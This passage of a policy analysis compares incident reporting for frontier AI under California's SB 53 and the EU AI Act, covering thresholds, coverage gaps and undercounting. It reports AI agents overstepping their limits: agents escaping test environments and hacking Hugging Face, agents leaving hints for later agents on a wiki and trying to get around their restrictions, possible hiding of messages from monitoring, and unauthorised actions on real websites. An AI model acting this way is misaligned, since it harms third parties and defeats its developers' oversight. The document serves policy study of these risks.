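SB 53 does not prescribe the length, contents or method of a summary. A company could send twenty pages of test results or two paragraphs concluding that the risk remains low. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also does not give Cal OES an express right to obtain the assessment behind the summary.

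An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the concessions to opponents. Cal OES must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. An analyst assigned to compare the companies' summaries would presumably qualify, so Cal OES can compare them if it assigns someone to do so.

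### Who can see the reports

The California Public Records Act normally lets people request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and internal-use summaries. The Legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers can still publish their own accounts, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

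Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether developers are filing at all. At the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She was uncertain even though the state may send incident reports to the Legislature.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may also share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, and they have no duty to share anything. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so Cal OES has no equivalent way to share a summary, even if it contains an alarming finding.

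The list also omits foreign regulators and other developers. SB 53 has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 78 that would let California send an incident report to Brussels. It may permit sharing with other American states, depending on whether "appropriate state agencies" means only California's. This could matter soon, because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If one company reports an attack that would work on its competitors' models, the law provides no procedure for passing the report to them, though Cal OES might still be able to issue a general warning that revealed nothing confidential.

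### Reporting to the federal government instead

SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with federal reporting rules in place of its own. Cal OES would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document would have to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents would have to be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then declare to Cal OES that it intended to follow the federal rules, and it would violate SB 53 if it broke them. Cal OES would have to revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer met these conditions.

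This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. But the federal regime would not need to include reporting to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from every developer that took the option. Its annual report might then show a sharp drop in incidents only because companies had started filing with the federal government instead. Cal OES could avoid this by arranging to receive copies, though SB 53 does not make this a condition of designation.

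There is no sign that Cal OES has used the option. Its portal page describes no federal alternative, and in September 2026 Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. A federal guidance document could also qualify. The federal government had so far worked to discourage state regulation, including through a December 2025 executive order that sought a uniform national policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so preemption could end the Californian reports without any decision by Cal OES.

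### Penalties

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large ones. A developer whose corporate group had $400 million in revenue last year has the same 15 days to report as OpenAI, but faces no penalty under the law if it misses the deadline.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Legislators cut the maximum per violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that failed to report one incident and skipped four quarterly summaries could owe up to $5 million if a court counted five violations. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. California's penalty is small enough that a large company might care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than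 the money.

Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Cal OES can notice that a quarterly summary is late and refer the matter, but it has no similar way to notice a missing incident report, because it does not know when an incident has occurred. An employee might know, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law and tell the Attorney General. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors who do the same work, but legislators removed that protection when they narrowed the bill.

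## Which developers and models fall outside the reporting duties

Both reporting duties depend on a model's training compute, which the developer estimates itself. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold usually has nothing to file, so it looks the same in the pooled reports as a company that had no incidents. Coverage, meaning whether the relevant firms report, therefore depends on how developers count compute and on who is responsible for a model that one company trains and another modifies.

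### Counting to 10^25 and 10^26

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It can also estimate compute from the model's design, which for many large language models gives roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold but about an eighth of California's.

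Outsiders rarely have these inputs. A developer that sells access to a closed model can keep all of them secret. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on.

The total also depends on what the developer includes. Under the Guidelines, it should count the compute it spent generating private training data, including data it threw away. It need not count failed experiments, or the training of a larger model that the new one was trained to imitate, a process called "distillation". A distilled model can therefore stay below 10^25 while gaining abilities from a model trained with far more compute. The Guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when it had used 1.04 × 10^25.

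SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error. It also doesn't require developers to tell Cal OES that they have trained a frontier model, so Cal OES has to learn who its filers are from the documents developers publish or from the news. The EU's AI Office receives such notifications and can ask for the calculation behind them.

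*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the European Commission can also designate models below the EU's threshold if they pose a systemic risk. California has no such power, although SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

Models can also leave the EU's class. The legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission expects the most advanced models to keep improving, so the developer of a model at 3 × 10^25 may have a stronger case each year for removing it from the class. Good safeguards are not a valid argument for removal, because the Commission considers that they manage a risk that still exists.

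As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold can instead miss capable models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, in about four and a half years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute, and SB 53 would not apply to it.

### The revenue threshold

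A frontier developer with group revenue of $500 million or less only has to send Cal OES incident reports, and faces no civil penalty for failing to file one.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it poorly reflects what the company's models can do. If a laboratory raised $3 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and had nothing to sell, Cal OES would receive no regular information about how it used its models internally. SB 53's threshold is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028.

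The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold and defines affiliates by control. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if a technology giant owns it, but not if the giant holds only a minority stake without control. Private companies need not publish their revenue, so outsiders may be unable to check this threshold either.

### Who has signed the Code

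In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The page says new signatures may take time to appear, but it doesn't explain the difference.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many developers have to report. The Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many signatories may never have to submit a Model Report. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has made the same incident-reporting commitments as OpenAI but must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

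Meta has not signed the code, as Soares (2026) confirmed in July in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta announced that month that it would sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Reinisch (2026) in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That code does not commit Meta to send safety reports to the AI Office. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that have released open-weight models, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

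Developers that refuse to sign the Code must still report serious incidents. The European Commission expects them to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and to explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office's enforcement powers also apply to them, including the power to have a model withdrawn from the market.

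The Guidelines also narrow the difference between signatories' and non-signatories' duties to report stolen weights. The AI Office interprets Article 55, which applies to both groups, as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights and a model copying itself outside the developer's systems. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that interpretation is correct. But the AI Office can fine non-signatories, so one that did not report stolen weights would risk a fine.

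The office has used its powers on companies outside the Code. In October 2026 it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The September list had only 22 companies, counting xAI, so at least nine of those companies were probably not signatories. The Commission has not named them. It seems to prefer persuasion when possible. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes technical discussions with companies as the main tool, with formal powers in reserve.

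### Eight developers under both laws

In the table, "Code reports" means the safety framework, Model Reports and incident reports that signatories send for models with systemic risk. Confirmed compute figures are lacking, so the entries are based on signatures, known filings and companies' own claims. The entries for the first four developers' duties in California are also based on Brookings' estimate of which developers the law covers.

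| Developer | Owed to the AI Office | Owed to Cal OES | Evidence and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Code reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Full signatory that has filed an incident report; the status of its unreleased models is disputed |
| Anthropic | Code reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Full signatory that has reported incidents, according to Virkkunen; same dispute |
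| Google | Code reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Full signatory; unclear which of its models pass each threshold |
| Meta | Incident reports, and proof of compliance by other means | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Not a signatory; claims to have reached the frontier |
| xAI | Code reports | Incident reports and summaries if a model is above 10^26 | Signed the safety chapter, which suggests that it expects to be covered; compute unconfirmed, but it belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue is far above $500 million |
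| Mistral AI | Code reports if a model is above 10^25 | Incident reports if a model is above 10^26; summaries too if group revenue is above $500 million | Full signatory, but that does not show that it has such a model |
| DeepSeek | Incident reports if a model on the EU market is above 10^25 or designated | Same conditions as Mistral AI | Not a signatory; compute and revenue unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | Same conditions as DeepSeek | Incident reports and summaries if a model is above 10^26 | Not a signatory; its revenue is far above $500 million, so the doubt is about compute |

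Despite its missing signature, Meta would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that its Muse Wonder model falls outside the EU's class, which consists of models that match the most advanced ones. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that the company says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude.

Coverage is weakest for the Chinese developers, because their compute is uncertain and both laws are harder to enforce against them. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't require an office in California, but the Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the EU market, and the Commission could restrict the model there. This threat is weaker against a developer of open weights, because people who have already downloaded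 the weights would keep their copies.

### Open weights and modified models

The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's strict reading of the exemption, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and a licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users does not qualify.

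The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the exemption does not extend to frontier models. By mid-October Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, but if the model poses systemic risk, Meta must report incidents either way. SB 53 has no open-source exemption.

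The larger, practical difficulty is that when people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no logs and may never learn that something went wrong. Users can also change the model, which may make it unclear who counts as its developer.

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate that figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and report serious incidents. The Commission acknowledged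 in 2025 that few modifications would meet the threshold.

SB 53 counts the compute used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning when determining whether a model meets its threshold. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet that threshold. If one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it, their combined compute could meet the threshold even if neither company used enough to count as a frontier developer.

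Suppose Tessel, the hypothetical developer in the example of the spoiled vaccines in Rotterdam, trains a new model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. Halden, a hypothetical robotics company, uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train the model to run warehouse machinery. The modified model then fails to follow its operator's commands, and a worker dies.

In Europe, the rule of thumb sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of Tessel's compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Halden used less, so under that rule it is not a provider and doesn't have to report on the model to the AI Office. Tessel may have to report, because a version of its model led to a death. But Tessel has to find out about the accident first, and it could then argue that Halden's training caused it. The Guidelines don't settle which of them should report.

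In California, the modified model counts as a frontier model because its training used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. Tessel used only 9 × 10^25 of them and Halden 2 × 10^25, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer of the model the warehouse was running, and nobody has to report the death to Cal OES. A court could instead count Tessel's compute toward Halden's total, since the statute includes the original training run. That reading would also cover a student who fine-tuned a 10^26 model for an afternoon, so it seems less likely to be what the Legislature meant.

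Halden's duty to report in Europe can depend on how much compute it used and whether Tessel disclosed its own. If Halden had used 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become a provider in Europe and had to report the death, while its position in California would be the same. If Tessel had kept its compute secret and Halden could not estimate it, Halden's threshold would have been about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Halden used six times that much, so it would have had to report.

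Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still treat whoever removed them as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. But it would first have to learn of the modification, and below the thresholds officials depend largely on voluntary reports, complaints and the press.

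### Models used only inside a company

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties begin only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face as an internal research model it never released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats this as a structural gap in the Act, which its drafters built around finished products.

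Others think the gap is smaller. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

The European Commission's Guidelines count an internal model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens every answer a public chatbot gives would probably qualify, while one that only helps researchers plan experiments probably would not. A model that writes much of the company's code is harder to classify.

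The second route may matter more. The Guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, as a single model. If a company has released a chatbot and is testing an unreleased agent built from the same run, the agent is a stage in the life of a model already on the market. Virkkunen appeared to rely on a similar idea when she said, according to Arab48, that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This reasoning does not cover an agent built from a new run that has put nothing on the market, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether an unreleased agent comes from such a run.

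Defining a model broadly enough to bring in some internal models could also delay the reporting duties for some released ones. The grace period for models released before August 2025 ends in August 2027, and the Guidelines apply it to a model's entire life cycle. A developer could argue that an agent it released in 2026 is a later stage of a 2024 model and is therefore covered by the grace period.

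SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. SB 53 therefore has a wider reach over internal models than the EU AI Act, even though its compute threshold is ten times higher.

### The case for narrow lines, and the yearly review

California's Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Commission makes a similar argument about companies that modify existing models. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most make few changes that a regulator needs to know about. There is also a political argument for limiting the duties, since CSIS found that the more modest American bills became law while the most demanding ones failed. Reason Foundation says routine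 filings can bury the useful ones, a risk that grows with the number of filers.

These are good reasons to exempt small companies from writing safety frameworks and quarterly summaries, which cost money even in a year without incidents, but weaker reasons to exempt them from reporting a death. A company files incident reports only when it has incidents, and one that has a serious incident may learn about a weakness in other companies' models. SB 53 partly follows this reasoning by applying the incident duty to frontier developers of any size. It could also require reports on smaller models when someone dies, though this would cause more disputes about which models count. The Legislature acknowledged in the same findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law.

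By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It cannot change them itself, and Reason Foundation doubts that it will always manage to persuade legislators. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

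Under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, the department must also consider whether a developer can find out before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can judge this in advance from compute, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Anyone with access to a released model can measure its test scores, but nobody can do so before the model exists. The department could recommend using both measures, as the EU's rules already allow, though this would complicate the definition and simplicity is also one of the statute's criteria. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

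## Which incidents get reported and which do not

Capture, the second of the five conditions, requires the relevant events to reach the pooled reports. But even a developer that falls under both laws decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies currently choose how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 are a good test of capture because OpenAI falls under both laws and outsiders know roughly what happened each time.

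### Three incidents at OpenAI

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the platform's systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and notified the AI Office. According to California, the company did not have to report it to Cal OES.

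The second involves DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it between 11 May and 2 July to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site. Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, documented this activity on their own website.

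The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, but all of this activity could legally count as a single incident. The number of agents is probably the least certain of the three figures, because it depends on telling agents apart by the traces they left.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about DseWiki. A Reuters story of 7 September, carried by CNA, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving a report from the company. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence because the Commission receives the reports. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the incident until the story came out. Regnier did not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office received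 it before the press coverage.

The third case is RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software packages. In September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

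### The three cases under each definition

The table applies the legal tests to publicly known facts. The entries are a plausible reading, and OpenAI's lawyers would contest several of them.

| Test | Hugging Face | DseWiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
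| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Possible, if agents obtained personal data | Possible, on the same condition | Possible, on the same condition |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Weak, since a wiki's owner can usually undo edits | Weak, unless an attack succeeded |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code and the Commission's Guidelines | Probably | Only if agents got past the site's security | Only if agents got past the site's security |
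| California: weight theft or tampering that causes injury | No | No | No |
| California: catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| California: deception of the developer | Arguable, but the state says the attack fell below the threshold | Possible, if agents hid their messages from OpenAI's monitoring | Little evidence either way |

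The Hugging Face attack has the strongest case for being reportable in Europe. A break-in at another company is hard to describe as anything but a cybersecurity breach, and Virkkunen has said that agents entered other companies' services and caused damage, according to ECO. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. If the agents had escaped from the test, searched Hugging Face's systems for a way in and found none, for example, OpenAI's safeguards would have failed just as badly, but there would have been no breach and probably no harm to report.

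Other lawyers doubt that the Act covers even the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That article is a second-hand account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which treated the incidents as a test of the law's limits. The dispute is partly about models that a company uses only internally and partly about the vague definition, which companies have criticised as confusing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

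DseWiki and RubyGems are harder to classify than the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there was probably nothing to report, because agents downloading public information harm nobody. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, which is still not a serious incident unless it led to one of the listed harms. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the Act in either case. The AI Office would have learned about the incident from the researchers, who published four months after it happened.

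In California, only the deception category could apply, because none of the three cases involved an injury. An official who relied only on the reports that SB 53 requires would probably not have heard of any of them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, which carries NPR's reporting, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

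The figure comes from a document the state wrote to win a case, and it is the state's description of what OpenAI told it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. In the statement KPBS quotes, he neither confirms nor disputes the number.

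The number is also ambiguous. "Lost control" could mean a break-in at another company or an agent that opened a forbidden web page for a few seconds. An event involving hundreds of agents, as at Hugging Face, could count once or hundreds of times.

Even so, the allegation helps in judging how many incidents the reporting rules capture. The Hugging Face attack is the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and the state says it fell below the reporting threshold. If the other 80 or so were milder, Cal OES may not have been entitled to a report on any of them. The Attorney General's office got its number by investigating one company. Ten days before the lawsuit, the AI Office was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been.

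KPBS describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, and the state wants the court to stop the conduct and award damages. Suing over a missing incident report would have been awkward because a state official had already told legislators that the main incident did not require one.

### From an event to a filed report

Officials receive a report only after an event has passed through three steps inside the company. In simplified form:

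**reports filed = events × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed**

Each share applies to the events that remain after the previous step.

The share of incidents a company detects depends on how closely it watches its agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. On 30 July, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Detection may also become more difficult, since the Commission has asked OpenAI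 and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

The second share depends on how the company's lawyers read the law. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, because it reported the Hugging Face attack but not the other two cases. This evidence is weak, particularly since Regnier's confirmation leaves only the RubyGems case unreported, but it would not be surprising for a company that could face fines to read the term narrowly.

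The third share consists of reports that a company knows it must file but doesn't. The company might miss a deadline, or decide that staying silent is safer than giving a regulator evidence. Outsiders can rarely detect these failures, because they would need to know both that the event happened and that the company had classified it as reportable.

The shares make trends in the number of reports hard to interpret. Suppose that a group of developers improves its monitoring between 2027 and 2028 and that its agents also become safer:

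| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 150 |
| Share detected | 30% | 80% |
| Share judged reportable | 20% | 20% |
| Share filed | 75% | 75% |
| Reports filed | 9 | 18 |

Reports double although events fall by a quarter. A legislator who saw only the bottom row would think the agents were getting worse, and developers would have reason to regret improving their monitoring. The error can also go the other way. If the developers' lawyers adopted a stricter reading in 2028 and judged only 5% of detected events reportable, the number of reports would fall to between four and five despite the better monitoring.

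Officials could avoid some of these mistakes by asking each developer how much of its agents' activity it had monitored and how it had found each incident. They should also sort incidents by when they happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model in testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The model submitted them in May and August, but a chart arranged by date of disclosure would place them in October.

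### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a fifth is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish.

For incidents, the first list could come from developers' reports and the second from outside researchers. If *n1* is the number of incidents on the first list, *n2* the number on the second and *m* the number on both, the estimated total is:

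**N = n1 × n2 / m**

Suppose developers report 24 incidents in a year, researchers find 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The developers reported 6 of the researchers' 15, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 33 different incidents, which leaves about 27 that neither group recorded.

The estimate assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails for AI incidents. If a company files a report because researchers have just published their findings, the overlap grows and the estimated total becomes too low. With 12 incidents on both lists instead of 6, the estimate would fall from 60 to 30. If researchers look specifically for incidents that companies have not reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

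Some incidents are also easier for everyone to find. On public websites such as DseWiki and RubyGems, agents leave traces that anyone can read. An agent that misbehaves inside a customer's private network may leave no public trace, in which case researchers cannot find the incident and the formula does not account for it. The method also fails if officials cannot tell whether two descriptions refer to the same event, or if the lists define an incident differently.

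The three OpenAI cases show how inaccurate the method can be with small numbers. Suppose the AI Office's list contained only Hugging Face and DseWiki, and the researchers' list only DseWiki and RubyGems. One case is on both lists, so the formula gives 2 × 2 / 1, or four incidents. California alleges more than 80. The two figures may not refer to the same kind of event, but policy should not be based on a method that can be wrong by a factor of twenty. The method would be more useful if each list had several dozen incidents and both used the same definition.

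Medicine has been measuring unreported harm for much longer. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and in half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%.

AI developers may report a larger share of incidents than doctors, who are numerous, busy and often under no legal duty to report. A few large companies with compliance departments and legal duties should find filing easier. But a developer may never see what its agent did on someone else's computer, whereas a doctor sees the patient. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for AI incidents, and the duties are very new. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident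 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Whistleblowers, customers and researchers

Because companies classify their own incidents, officials need other ways to hear about them. The AI Office runs three, which Help Net Security describes.

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a model developer or to some providers of AI systems, including engineers and contractors. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool is the best check on companies that find an incident and decide not to report it, because an employee may know about that decision. It does little to reveal incidents that nobody at the company has noticed.

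A second channel lets businesses that build products on another company's model report its developer if they suspect it of breaking the rules. In the invented Rotterdam case, the software company whose agent muted the cold store's alarms could have used this channel if Tessel had received the logs and never filed a report. Such companies often see the harm first, but they have a reason not to report the developer because their products depend on it.

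The general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents, and it is not anonymous. A member of the public who wanted to report a runaway agent, for example after finding strange edits on their website, would have to write to the AI Office in some other way or go to a journalist.

California also takes reports from the public and protects some whistleblowers, but the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the state is least likely to get staff reports from the companies where it most needs them.

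Independent researchers have so far exposed more incidents than any official channel is known to have. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. But volunteers can search only the public internet, and they may be unable to prove whose agent took the actions they find. GovAI therefore recommends that agents be more reliably traceable to their developers, and that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Both measures would also help officials check a company's account of an incident months later.

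Even these checks depend on a developer who can be identified and questioned. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting partly because open models lack such a developer in practice. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which AI models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, no company would have logs of its activity, and probably no one would have a duty to report it.

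Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They say the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results.

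### The case for wider reporting

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047. After the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's narrow definition, he called the narrowing a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, give him some support. They justify incident reporting partly as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Reports of deaths and injuries serve that purpose badly, because a model may have had a dangerous capability for months before it hurts anyone. The Hugging Face attack injured no one but revealed what groups of agents could do, and a law meant to reveal emerging capabilities should have covered it.

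OpenAI agrees that the law needs to change. In August it proposed requiring monitoring during training and evaluation, which would increase the share of events that companies detect. A wider definition alone would not do this. OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its competitors, and in being seen to support them after a scandal, but those interests don't make the proposal a bad one.

Newsom's order in September gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, carries that date, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the Governor released it two days later. Its recommendations on reporting, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them, would:

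- expand the reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies;
- shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

The report also proposes that licensed outside auditors continuously assess developers. According to UA.News, the auditors would give state regulators their findings unredacted. This may matter more than the new deadline for which incidents get reported, because an auditor with access to a company's models and tests could notice incidents that the company had missed or had classified as minor. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on other platforms, so the state already believes that there are more incidents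 than the known ones.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", according to CalMatters.

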